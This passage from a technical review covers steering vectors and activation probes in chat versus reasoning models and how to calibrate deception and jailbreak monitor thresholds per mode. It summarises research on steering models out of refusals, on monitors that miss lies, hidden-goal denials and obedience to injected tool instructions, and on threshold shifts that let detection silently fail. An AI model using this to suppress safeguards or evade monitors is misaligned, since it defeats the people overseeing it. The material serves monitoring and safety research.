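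FIBS also uses replay, but only for training. It trains its probes mainly on text that other models wrote, then applies them to the activations of the agent under test. The results on large agents suggest that probes trained on replayed text can give useful information about a model's own conduct.

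## Steering vectors from chat models applied to reasoning models

The experiments in the last few sections measured a model's activations without changing them. In steering experiments, researchers add a direction to the activations while the model writes and check whether its behaviour changes. If a direction learned in chat also controlled a reasoning model, that would be good evidence that both modes use the same internal feature. The evidence so far is mixed, and the most-cited kind of failure has several possible explanations.

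### Why steering is a harder test

A direction that makes an accurate probe can fail as a steering vector, because it may have no effect on what the model does. A direction can also steer a model well and be a poor probe. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction that made a reasoning model backtrack (drop one line of thought and try another) much more often. The same direction was nearly useless as a probe, since it was active across much of the text and the model sometimes backtracked when it was inactive.

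Steering is also difficult because a model processes the text it has already written and can correct itself when that text goes off topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five chat models towards topics unrelated to the question. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then explained probability fairly well, although the steering continued throughout. This kind of recovery occurred in 3.8% of Llama-3.3-70B's replies and in under 1% of the smaller models' replies. Without steering, the models never restarted an answer.

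Most of these restarts seem to be reactions to the off-topic text. When the researchers gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it restarted in 7–13.5% of cases and nearly always improved. The steered model restarted in only 2–3% of cases and improved in about half of them.

None of the five models reasons before answering. A reasoning model may write thousands of words first, and its training has made it good at reconsidering, so it has many more chances to return to the answer it would have given without steering. But the steering is also active while the model reasons, and could change the reasoning too.

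### A bias direction that worked in only one of two siblings

*Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* (Liu and Sreedhar, 2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 into the same architecture. Liu and Sreedhar wrote 470 test items covering 11 kinds of cognitive bias, such as base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is) and the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together more likely than one of them alone). Each item has a tempting answer, called the lure, and the lure rate is how often a model gives it.

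Liu and Sreedhar took the direction of a linear probe that reads activations just before the model starts to write. They added it to the model's activations, at a constant strength in each run, on the three categories where the models were most vulnerable. In the chat model, the lure rate rose steadily from 31% at one end of the range of strengths to 69% at the other (37.5 percentage points), and every output remained coherent. In the R1 distillation, they tried four layers and found only small, irregular changes. At layer 31, the highest and lowest lure rates differed by 5.0 points, which is around six answers if the 11 categories are about equally large.

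The distinction between biased and unbiased cases was still linearly decodable in the R1 distillation, so a probe could have worked where steering did not. The R1 distillation also still had bias to reduce. It gave the lure less often than the chat model overall (25.5% against 33.2%), but it remained highly vulnerable to base-rate and conjunction items. By contrast, in the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3, an open model family, the chat version gave the lure 19.6% of the time and the reasoning version 0.4%, which leaves almost nothing to steer. A low lure rate doesn't mean that a model answers correctly, since it can give a different wrong answer.

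It is unclear whether Liu and Sreedhar steered the R1 distillation with the chat model's direction or fitted a new one. Their abstract describes a direction that controls the chat model but doesn't transfer cleanly to the R1 distillation, which suggests they reused the chat model's direction. But it also says that the four layers included the R1 distillation's own "probe peak", so they must have trained probes on that model too, and they may have steered with those. If they reused the chat model's direction, the bias direction may have rotated during training. If they fitted a new one, nothing was transferred, and the result means that a direction that separates the cases in the R1 distillation doesn't control its answers.

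The steering may also have been too weak or applied in the wrong place. Liu and Sreedhar used the same fixed scale for both models, but the strength a model needs depends partly on the size of its activations. Additional checks on the final answer also showed no effect, but in those checks steering hardly changed the model's predictions on the prompt. Layer 31, counting from zero, is the last of the model's 32 layers, so steering there changes the choice of the next word without passing through any further layers. Ward and colleagues found that their backtracking vectors worked best around layer 10 of the same R1 distillation.

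Liu and Sreedhar conclude only that a fixed push that steers the chat model can fail to give comparable control over the R1 distillation. They don't rule out that a calibrated push that varies over time, a push at several layers, or a nonlinear method could work.

### The thinking switch

Liu and Sreedhar also examined Qwen3-8B, whose think and no-think modes use the same weights and differ only in the template. They found that the two templates produced different geometries at a position they call P0, which appears to be the last position before the model starts writing. These geometries didn't transfer between the templates.

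The model hasn't reasoned yet at the position tested, so this result isn't direct evidence that reasoning makes a chat direction fail. With thinking off, Qwen3's last token before the answer follows an empty reasoning block, which is absent with thinking on. A direction fitted at one of these positions could fail at the other because the preceding template tokens differ, even if the model represents the question in the same way. Liu and Sreedhar treat the result as a diagnostic and don't claim to have found a direction whose meaning holds across templates. They also found that the linear separation between cases changed over the trace, but they don't interpret this as evidence of separate causal stages of reasoning. A Qwen3 chat probe trained on the last token before the answer will probably have the same problem, because thinking mode has no exactly equivalent token.

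In another Qwen3 model, steering worked better with thinking on. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether Qwen3-4B would call a tool or answer without one. They built a steering vector from activations just before the reasoning began, and added it both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated text. They tested this on the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks, with 100 test cases for each direction of steering.

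| Decisions reversed in Qwen3-4B at the strongest push | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| When2Call, pushed towards a tool call | 62% | 29% |
| When2Call, pushed away from a tool call | 49% | 18% |
| BFCL, pushed towards a tool call | 53% | 27% |
| BFCL, pushed away from a tool call | 26% | 20% |

The gap was smaller with weaker steering, and at one setting both modes were at 12%. Steering with an unrelated true-or-false direction of similar size reversed no decisions, so the effect wasn't just a result of perturbing the model.

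The paper describes only vectors built from activations just before reasoning. If the same vector was used in both modes, the weaker effect with thinking off could mean that the vector transfers poorly from reasoning to chat, rather than that chat mode is harder to steer. Wang and colleagues also found that Qwen3 often reasons in its visible answer with thinking off, so the two conditions do not cleanly separate reasoning from its absence.

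The reasoning often supported the steered decision. Two language-model judges sorted the steered responses into six categories. Steering towards a tool call on When2Call reversed 62 decisions. The judges chose the same category for 58 of these, and attributed 53 of the 58 to invented facts, default values or user intentions. In a similar case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool was a volume control. Without steering, Qwen3-4B responded that it couldn't play the song, but with steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

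When steered away from tool calls on When2Call, the model kept its original decision in about half of the cases, and its average reasoning in those cases grew from 208 tokens to 477. Reasoning also grew in the cases where the decision changed, so a longer trace was not a reliable sign that the model had resisted the steering.

The steering strength had to suit the model here too. For GLM-Z1-9B, another reasoning model, Esakkiraja and colleagues used strengths of 4 to 12 on When2Call but 10 to 30 on BFCL, where its activations were much larger. The strongest steering towards a tool call reversed 21% of decisions on When2Call and 79% on BFCL. With differences this large within one model, a single failed sweep at fixed strengths is weak evidence that a model resists steering.

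### Refusal and the written trace

Researchers have found that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a harmful request. A chat model has to begin refusing or complying in its first few words, but a reasoning model can settle on either one at any point in its reasoning trace.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied refusal in the same R1 distillation of Llama. They steered the model against refusal on 100 harmful requests, all of which it normally refuses, and compared the results with the reasoning trace held fixed, removed or regenerated.

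| Steering | Reasoning trace | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| On | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| On | Removed | 70% |
| On | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| None | The trace written under steering | 48% |

A second version of the direction reversed 43% with the original trace held fixed. Results varied by layer, and these two figures are the best.

Steering reversed 39% of refusals with the original trace in place and 70% with it removed, so the trace's reasons for refusing had weakened the effect of steering. When the model could write a new trace under steering, steering reversed 94% of refusals. The new trace still reversed 48% after steering stopped. If the new trace and steering had independent effects, the 48% and 39% would combine to only about 68%, so they seem to reinforce each other.

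Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more robust to interventions on activations alone. This is true when the trace is fixed. In ordinary use, however, steering also affects the trace as the model writes it, and in that condition refusal was about as easy to reverse as in chat models. The 70% figure isn't a chat result, because DeepSeek trained this model to reason first, and answering without a trace is unusual for it.

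The study tested one small model. Its automatic classifier agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 responses, so differences of a few points mean little. Yang and colleagues noticed that ethical reasons were prominent in the original traces and missing from the steered ones, but they didn't check this across all the cases or test whether those reasons caused the refusals.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested how much the reasoning trace affects refusal without steering. They gave 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts to two R1 distillations, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and generated five traces per prompt and five answers per trace. In all four models, answers that shared a trace varied much less than answers that shared only a prompt. For GPT-OSS-20B, the trace almost completely determined whether the model refused.

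They then looked at prompts where different traces led to opposite outcomes, and regenerated the rest of each trace from successive points. In the R1 distillation of Llama, the first sentence often determined the outcome. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same openings had broadly similar effects in an R1 distillation of Qwen, which may have learned the pattern from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually.

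This differs from Esakkiraja and colleagues' finding that a probe could predict tool calls before any reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9. Whether a model calls a tool often depends on facts already in the prompt, such as whether a suitable tool exists. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts on which the model could plausibly make either decision. How early a steering vector or probe can work therefore depends on the type of decision, how evenly balanced the case is, and the mode.

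Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested refusal directions. Removing them increased compliance with harmful requests in all four models, but less reliably than in chat models, and typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5–30%. In chat models, the same intervention does little other damage.

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* separates three directions in GPT-OSS-120B. The harmfulness direction reflects how harmful the request seems before any reasoning. Steering along it changed behaviour smoothly, though strong steering damaged the model's abilities. The refusal direction separated refusals from compliance best of the three, but steering along it made the model deliberate endlessly. The mismatch direction reflects whether the prompt and the reasoning trace fit together, and it affected how closely the answer followed the reasoning.

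The refusal direction had the highest AUROC of these directions as a probe, so a developer choosing by AUROC would have picked it, but it was very poor for steering. The study also gives a plausible reason why a single chat vector might have less control over a reasoning model. If the answer depends on how harmful the request seems, on the reasoning, and on how the two are combined, changing only one of these may not be enough.

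### Vectors that do control reasoning models

Vectors built from a reasoning model's own traces can change how it reasons. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tested this on three R1 distillations with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (June 2025). GPT-4o labelled parts of the traces from 500 tasks with behaviours such as backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing an example. The researchers built a vector for each behaviour and tested it on 50 new tasks. Adding a vector generally made its behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer.

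Venhoff and colleagues chose each layer by estimating how much a change there would affect the next word, rather than by how well a probe could separate the cases. For the Llama distillation they chose layer 12, close to the layer that worked best for Ward and colleagues. That choice may partly explain why they succeeded where Liu and Sreedhar failed with the same model. The target also matters, because backtracking shows up in the next sentence, while a bias has to last through the whole trace to affect the final answer. Venhoff and colleagues also stopped each response at 1,000 tokens, so their results provide little evidence about whether a model would return to its earlier course over a much longer trace.

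Other vectors control how long a model reasons. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found directions in reasoning models that changed the number of reasoning tokens but not the length of the answer. Steering towards less reasoning also lowered performance.

These vectors came from reasoning models, so they show that reasoning models can be steered but don't test transfer from another kind of model. Ward and colleagues tested part of this by running the same reasoning traces through the R1 distillation of Llama and through base Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no reasoning training, and building a backtracking vector from each. They used activations from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, which makes it less likely that the vectors merely represent the word "wait".

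The base model's steering vector made the R1 distillation backtrack about as reliably as the distillation's own vector did, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither made the base model backtrack. The direction therefore existed before the reasoning training, but it produced backtracking only in the trained model. The base model's vector transferred between two sets of weights, but both vectors came from reasoning traces. A vector built from chat answers would also have to transfer between kinds of text.

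R1 distillations may also be a poor guide to other reasoning models. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues later tried to turn base models into reasoning models by steering (*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, 2025). The base model wrote the text, and wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next word, the researchers added one of 5 to 15 vectors fitted to the base model. They used the reasoning model's activations to choose the vector.

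For four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the gap in mathematics performance between the base and reasoning models. For four R1 distillations it recovered 11%, with essentially no recovery in the two smallest. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation gives it new ones. The two groups also differ in their training data, so the training method may not explain all of the difference in recovery. If the researchers are right, vectors from a model without reasoning training should transfer better to models trained by reinforcement learning than to the R1 distillations used in most of these experiments.

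### Failed transfer or failed steering

Several of these studies used the R1 distillation of Llama, so some of the results are easier to compare. The table covers four studies that added a vector to this model's activations.

| Study | Source of the vector | Behaviour | Effect in the R1 distillation of Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Sreedhar | Unclear: the chat model or the R1 distillation | Cognitive bias | Irregular changes, range of 5.0 points |
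| Yang and colleagues | R1 distillation | Refusal | 94% of refusals reversed when the trace is rewritten |
| Venhoff and colleagues | R1 distillation | Backtracking and similar habits | More or less of the behaviour, as intended |
| Ward and colleagues | Base model reading reasoning traces | Backtracking | About as strong as the model's own vector |

This model can clearly be steered, so something more specific must explain the failure with bias. The direction may have changed between the sibling models, bias may be harder to control than backtracking, or the layer and strength may have been wrong. The type of vector may also matter. The successful vectors were differences between class means, while Liu and Sreedhar used a probe's weights, but those weights did steer the chat model.

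Applying a chat vector and a reasoning vector to the same reasoning model, over a range of layers and strengths, would distinguish between these explanations. If only the reasoning vector changed the behaviour, the chat vector would have failed to transfer. If neither did, the behaviour would be hard to steer with a single direction. Ward and colleagues made nearly this comparison for backtracking, but with a base model instead of a chat model. None of the studies here made it for deception or harm. Wang, Zhang and Sun came closest for deception by steering QwQ-32B with a vector from its own prompts, but they had no chat vector for comparison.

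A failed steering vector is therefore weak evidence about whether a chat probe will still work. In Liu and Sreedhar's study, the bias remained decodable after steering had stopped working, which is consistent with reasoning changing how the model used the information without removing it. Concept shift, where the link between activations and labels changes, could make both steering and probes fail, but only testing the probe on labelled data would reveal it. Steering failures are a greater concern for developers who plan to use a chat vector as a safety control. They would need to measure its effect on final answers while the model writes its whole trace freely, because the same intervention reversed 39% of refusals when the trace was fixed and 94% when the model wrote a new one.

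## Setting the alarm threshold separately for each mode

If a probe trained on chat responses still ranks deceptive or harmful cases above innocent ones in reasoning mode, the developer can keep the probe but may need to set a new alarm threshold for that mode.

### A shift that leaves the ranking alone

Suppose the scores of honest chat answers are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of deceptive ones with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the honest answers and catches 75% of the deceptive ones. The table shows how this threshold performs if reasoning raises or lowers every score by 1.

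| | Chat | Every score 1 higher | Every score 1 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| False-positive rate at 2.33 | 1.0% | 9.2% | 0.04% |
| Recall at 2.33 | 75% | 95% | 37% |

After the upward shift, reviewers get about 920 false alarms per 10,000 honest answers instead of 100, and they would soon complain. The downward shift is harder to notice because false alarms almost disappear, which looks like an improvement. But the monitor then misses 63% of lies instead of 25%. Moving the threshold by 1 in the same direction as the scores fixes either problem completely.

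AUROC does not reveal either failure. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* reports that AUROC for detecting planted errors differed by at most 0.004 between the instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3-4B. This is encouraging evidence about the signal, but a single threshold might still not work for both versions.

Real scores can also bunch up near the threshold, so a small shift has a large effect. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors that use a model's internal signals to recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. On Llama-2, one detector caught 11% of one type of attack at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. The probe for false reports that Zhang and colleagues tested on Gemini's transcripts was similarly sensitive to the exact threshold.

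### The correction to the Apollo probe's recall

When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the Apollo probe, they could match its published performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores an answer by taking the mean of its token scores, so a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary answers should be the 99th percentile of those answers' mean scores. The code instead used the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the ordinary answers. With the threshold computed from the means, recall on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

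Since recall fell, the corrected threshold must be higher, and the old one probably flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers. This is a little surprising, because single-token scores usually vary more than answer averages, which would make their 99th percentile too high a threshold. Differences in answer length could explain it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 ordinary answers are five tokens long and score high, while the rest are 200 tokens long. The short ones are 2% of the answers but only 0.05% of the tokens, so they barely affect the token percentile.

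The correction doesn't change the probe's AUROC. But lengths differ far more between chat answers and reasoning traces than among chat answers, so the same mistake could cause larger errors in a monitor that covers both. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that their threshold was unstable, and that even using a different layer could change recall a lot.

### Thresholds on unfamiliar innocent traffic

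A threshold set correctly on one set of harmless prompts can flag too many prompts in another. Tehabsim and colleagues trained linear probes on four older chat models and set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, the probes flagged 12–20%. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could have produced a rate of up to about 9%.

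Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts instead brought the false-positive rate back to 3–5%, but reduced the average share of jailbreaks caught from 77–95% to 40–71%. Much of the earlier recall had depended on thresholds that also produced the extra false alarms. Part of the problem was that the probes had also been trained on Dolly prompts, which received unusually low scores.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a larger failure in a guardrail that compares texts instead of reading activations. With calibrated thresholds, the guardrail flagged none of 192 innocent replies from either of two models. With the same thresholds on new task templates and source formats, it flagged 8% of one model's innocent replies and 36% of the other's.

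Neither study changed the model's mode. Switching from chat to reasoning usually changes the text at least as much as a new set of prompts does, so a developer should expect to need a different threshold until a test shows otherwise. Sometimes the old threshold still works. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a probe that, with a threshold set on the training distribution, caught 94% of one model's false denials of a hidden goal and flagged 3% of another model's honest denials.

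### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, gives a rule for choosing the threshold without assuming that scores follow a normal distribution or any other particular shape. For a target false-positive rate α, it works like this:

1. Collect n innocent cases that the probe did not train on.
2. Score each one exactly as the live monitor will.
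3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Flag any new case that scores above it.

With 500 innocent calibration cases and a target of 1%, k is 495.99 rounded up to 496, so the threshold is the 496th smallest score and four cases lie above it.

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, which means that the n calibration cases and the new innocent case would be equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, leaving ties aside. The monitor flags it only if it lands in one of the top n + 1 − k places, so

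P(false alarm) = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

For the 500 cases, this is 5/501, or just under 1%. A poor probe gets the same guarantee as a good one because the rule uses no bad cases. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) notes that, for its own threshold, a limit on false alarms doesn't limit the number of unsafe cases missed. Measuring recall still requires labelled bad cases.

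If reasoning raises the scores, new innocent cases are not exchangeable with the chat cases, so the guarantee fails. The method does not detect this. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) describes an extreme case from the classification of network traffic. Two language models kept 77–78% accuracy on a new dataset, but their answer sets, which were supposed to include the correct answer 90% of the time, never included it. The models' confidence had shifted relative to the old cutoff.

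Mislabelled calibration cases can also set the threshold too high. If 2% of the supposedly honest answers in the example at the start of this section are actually lies, the 1% threshold rises from 2.33 to about 3.1, and recall falls from 75% to 46%. Mislabelling is a particular risk with reasoning traces because their labels are harder to check.

### How many innocent cases a target needs

With fewer than 99 innocent cases and a target of 1%, k is larger than n, so no score is high enough to serve as the threshold and the monitor can never raise an alarm. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes the opposite problem for a rule that limits missed violations, which blocks everything when there are too few labelled violations.

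Ninety-nine cases are enough for the guarantee, but it holds only on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. With one particular set of 99, the true false-positive rate has a 37% chance of exceeding 1% and a 14% chance of exceeding 2%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses a stricter standard, under which the true rate must be below α with confidence 1 − δ. If the threshold is the highest of n independent innocent scores, the true rate exceeds α with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, or less if scores can tie. Setting this equal to δ gives the minimum,

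n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

| Target false-positive rate | Minimum for the average guarantee | Minimum for 95% confidence | Needed for a typical error of a fifth of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | About 500 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | About 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | About 25,000 |

At either minimum, the threshold is the highest innocent score, so one odd case can push it up far enough to ruin recall. With the sample sizes in the last column, about 25 innocent cases score above the threshold, so no single case can move it much. Chat logs can easily supply 25,000 innocent cases. Labelled reasoning traces are harder to get in that number, and complete agent runs are harder still.

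### Why the steps of one run are not separate cases

A hundred agent runs of 30 steps each produce 3,000 steps, but these may be too few to set a threshold for a 1% target because the steps of a run share a task, a set of tools and most of their context. If something about one innocent task raises the probe's scores, all 30 of its steps may score high. Those steps are exactly 1% of the total, so that single run could determine the threshold.

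The more strongly false alarms cluster within runs, the less information the steps provide. If the correlation between false alarms on two steps of the same run is 0.3, the 3,000 steps estimate the false-positive rate per step only as precisely as about 310 independent steps would (3,000/(1 + 29 × 0.3)). Steps within a run may also not be exchangeable, because the context at step 30 differs systematically from the context at step 1.

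The simplest solution is to count each run as one case and use its highest step score in the conformal rule. The target then limits the share of innocent runs with any alarm, which is usually what matters to reviewers. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested such a rule on mathematical solutions and on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. Their scores came mainly from separate models that read the text. They applied one threshold to every step and flagged the whole sequence if any score crossed it. False alarms stayed within the target when calibration and test data came from the same source. In the mathematics test, the monitor typically flagged incorrect solutions about halfway through.

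Longer runs are more likely to trigger a false alarm, so the calibration runs must be about as long as the live ones. If steps were independent, a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent 30-step runs would flag 2.6% of innocent 78-step runs.

Gao's tests on agents show that even a carefully calibrated threshold can exceed its target false-alarm rate on new tasks. Gao used activation probes to predict whether an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B would obey instructions planted in tool results in the AgentDojo benchmark. Gao counted ten attempts at the same task as one case, and calibrated on 100 independent cases for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. On new tasks, the activation probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and a monitor that combined it with text features did so in 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false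 alarms would have been only about 0.2%, so the new tasks must have differed in some way that affected the scores.

A second probe, which averaged the activations over the agent's whole input, ranked single attempts with an AUROC of 0.92. But at the threshold for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed a planted instruction. In another benchmark, where the agent operated business software through a browser, Gao had only 23 independent innocent cases. Even a 10% false-alarm target needs 29 such cases for 95% confidence, so Gao's procedure reported that it couldn't set a threshold, instead of counting the resulting lack of alarms as a false-positive rate of zero.

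### Reweighting chat cases

Suppose a developer has many innocent chat cases and plenty of unlabelled reasoning activations, but no reasoning cases known to be innocent. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extend the conformal rule to this situation. Each chat case counts in proportion to the density ratio r(h), which a classifier trained to tell the two modes apart can estimate. For a new reasoning case with activation h, chat case i gets the share

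p_i = r(h_i) / (Σ_j r(h_j) + r(h)),

and the new case gets the remaining share, r(h) / (Σ_j r(h_j) + r(h)), which the method places at a score of infinity. The threshold is the lowest score at which the running total of shares, added from the lowest score upward, reaches 1 − α. If every ratio is 1, this is the ordinary rule.

The ratio compares all reasoning activations with all chat activations, although the calibration cases are all innocent. Under covariate shift, this mismatch doesn't change the shares. A given activation is equally likely to be innocent in both modes, so the ratio for innocent cases alone differs only by a constant factor, which cancels out when the shares are calculated.

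Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise, with five input variables. The intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. After an artificial covariate shift, ordinary intervals contained it 82.2% of the time. Weighting raised this to 90.8% with the true ratios and 91.0% with estimated ones. The weighted results varied more between trials than results without a shift, because weighting reduces the effective sample size.

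Five variables are far fewer than the 4,096 numbers in an activation of Llama-3.1-8B. The more easily a classifier separates the modes, the larger the ratios for typical reasoning cases. A new case whose share of the total weight exceeds α gets an infinite threshold. In the earlier example of poor overlap, ten of the 1,000 chat cases resembled reasoning and had a weight of 90.1 each. About 90% of reasoning cases would be like those ten, each with a share of 90.1/1,090.1, or 8.3%. The monitor would keep false alarms within a 1% target by never flagging these cases, whatever their scores.

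The method also fails under concept shift, because innocent chat cases then can't stand in for innocent reasoning traces, however the developer weights them.

### One threshold per mode

A developer who has innocent cases from every mode can apply the ordinary conformal rule to each mode separately, which statisticians call Mondrian conformal prediction. For mode g with n_g innocent cases, the threshold is the ⌈(n_g + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of those cases' scores. The false-alarm guarantee then holds within each mode. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out this result for any fixed division into groups.

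A single threshold for mixed traffic has no such guarantee, as the review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) points out. Suppose innocent traffic is half chat and half reasoning, and reasoning raises every score by 1, as in the first example. A shared threshold of about 3.07 then keeps the overall false-positive rate at 1%.

| | Chat: false positives, recall | Reasoning: false positives, recall |
|---|---|---|
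| Shared threshold of 3.07 | 0.1%, 47% | 1.9%, 82% |
| Separate thresholds of 2.33 and 3.33 | 1%, 75% | 1%, 75% |

The shared threshold meets its target overall, but nearly all its false alarms occur in reasoning mode, and it misses more than half the lies in chat. *libconform v0.1.0* (2019), a paper on a software library, cites a real classifier with an error rate near 5% overall but 11.7% in one category.

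*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) tested separate thresholds for the different roles in language models' tool calls. A separate fixed threshold for each role met the risk target in 19 of 24 test conditions. A single fixed threshold for all roles met it in 14, and a single conformal threshold met it in 12. Separate thresholds therefore helped even when conditions changed, but the formal guarantee didn't extend to a new set of tasks.

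The drawback of separate thresholds is that every mode needs its own calibration cases. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) found that thresholds were less stable in small groups, the smallest of which had 32 people. A group of that size would be too small to set a usable threshold at a 1% target.

| Method | Calibration data needed | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | Innocent cases from the same mix of modes as live traffic | The mix or the scores change; one mode can exceed the target even if they don't |
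| Weighted conformal | Innocent chat cases, unlabelled reasoning activations, accurate density ratios | The modes barely overlap, or the same activation means something different when the model reasons |
| Separate threshold per mode | Enough innocent cases from each mode | A mode has too few cases, or its own traffic changes |

Separate thresholds for chat and reasoning are usually the best choice, because collecting a few hundred innocent reasoning cases is much easier than reliably estimating density ratios in thousands of dimensions.

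### A simulation of tool use that gets worse

Separate thresholds for each mode don't help when conditions change within tool use, for example because a search tool starts to return worse documents. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) simulated such a change and compared three policies for deciding whether to accept a run or intervene. Each artificial run could fail when retrieving evidence, using a tool or writing the final answer, and all three steps became harder midway through the test. The target was to keep risk, the rate at which a policy accepts runs that contain a failure, at or below 8%.

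| Policy | Risk after the change | Share of runs with an intervention, whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated on the final answer only | 0.104 | 56.8% |
| Calibrated on the whole run | 0.013 | 64.3% |
| ToolChain-CRC: whole run, with more weight on similar calibration runs | 0.006 | 67.7% |

Most of the improvement came from scoring the whole run, since a final answer can look fine after an earlier step has failed. Over 20 repetitions with new random data, scoring the whole run reduced the average risk from 0.110 to 0.024. Adapting to the change as well reduced it only slightly further, to 0.019.

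The simulation involved no language model and no activations, so it can't show how well a probe would do. The policies also achieved low risk by intervening in more than half of all runs, which is too often for most products. After a change, ToolChain-CRC's guarantee depends on an assumption about how quickly risk can grow as runs become less like the calibration runs. Opoku and Banahene suggest estimating that rate from data and treating the result as a warning, not as proof of safety.

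### A procedure for a monitor that covers all three modes

1. Decide what counts as one case. For chat it is normally one answer, for reasoning one trace with its answer, and for tool use one complete run. Compute the calibration scores on these cases with the live monitor's own pooling and chat template, including any deletion of earlier reasoning.

2. Sort cases into modes by what the model did as well as by its settings. Qwen3 often reasons in its visible answer with thinking off, so open-ended chat answers may need a threshold of their own.

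3. Collect innocent cases for each mode from realistic traffic, and avoid the sources of the probe's training data. Check a sample by hand for hidden bad cases. For a 1% target, 299 independent cases per mode is a sensible minimum and 2,500 is much better.

4. Divide the false alarms that reviewers can handle among the modes. Suppose a service has 90,000 innocent chat answers, 9,000 innocent reasoning answers and 1,000 innocent agent runs a day. A 1% target in every mode would produce about 1,000 false alarms. With 0.1% for chat and 1% for the other two, there would be about 190. Chat is also the mode where the thousands of cases needed for a 0.1% target are easiest to find.

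5. Set each mode's threshold with the conformal rule. If a mode has too few cases, choose a looser target or send a random sample of that mode's cases to reviewers until there are enough.

6. Test each threshold on new innocent cases and on known bad ones, and report the false-positive rate and recall for each mode. If recall is poor even though the false-positive rate is on target, moving the threshold won't help and the probe itself needs work.

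7. Keep checking after launch. At a true rate of 1%, 1,000 new innocent cases should produce about ten false alarms, and 20 or more would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. Reviewers should also read some cases that the monitor did not flag, because a downward shift in scores produces fewer alarms, not more. Any change to the model, the chat template, the tools or the usual length of runs calls for new calibration cases in the modes it affects.

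## Training probes that carry over between modes

If a chat-trained probe still misses lies after the developer resets its threshold for reasoning mode, the developer needs a better probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues built one mainly by using larger and more varied training data, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues repaired theirs by fitting a second classifier on reasoning traces. Other researchers have tried to stop the probe from learning things that merely accompany lying in its training data, but they tested almost all of these remedies only on chat.

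### What can pass for honesty in chat data

Apollo Research notes on its page *All Science Papers* that its probe gave much lower scores to ordinary chat unrelated to deception, so it may partly detect text about deception rather than deception itself. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested for more specific confounders in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026). They rebuilt eight earlier linear probes, one in two versions, and wrote three sets of questions in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it.

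The first confounder is likelihood. Models usually give true answers a higher probability than false ones, so a probe could pass most tests by detecting how likely an answer is. In the likelihood test, the model plays a quiz whose rules reward wrong answers, and after 16 rounds it gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the true one on every test question.

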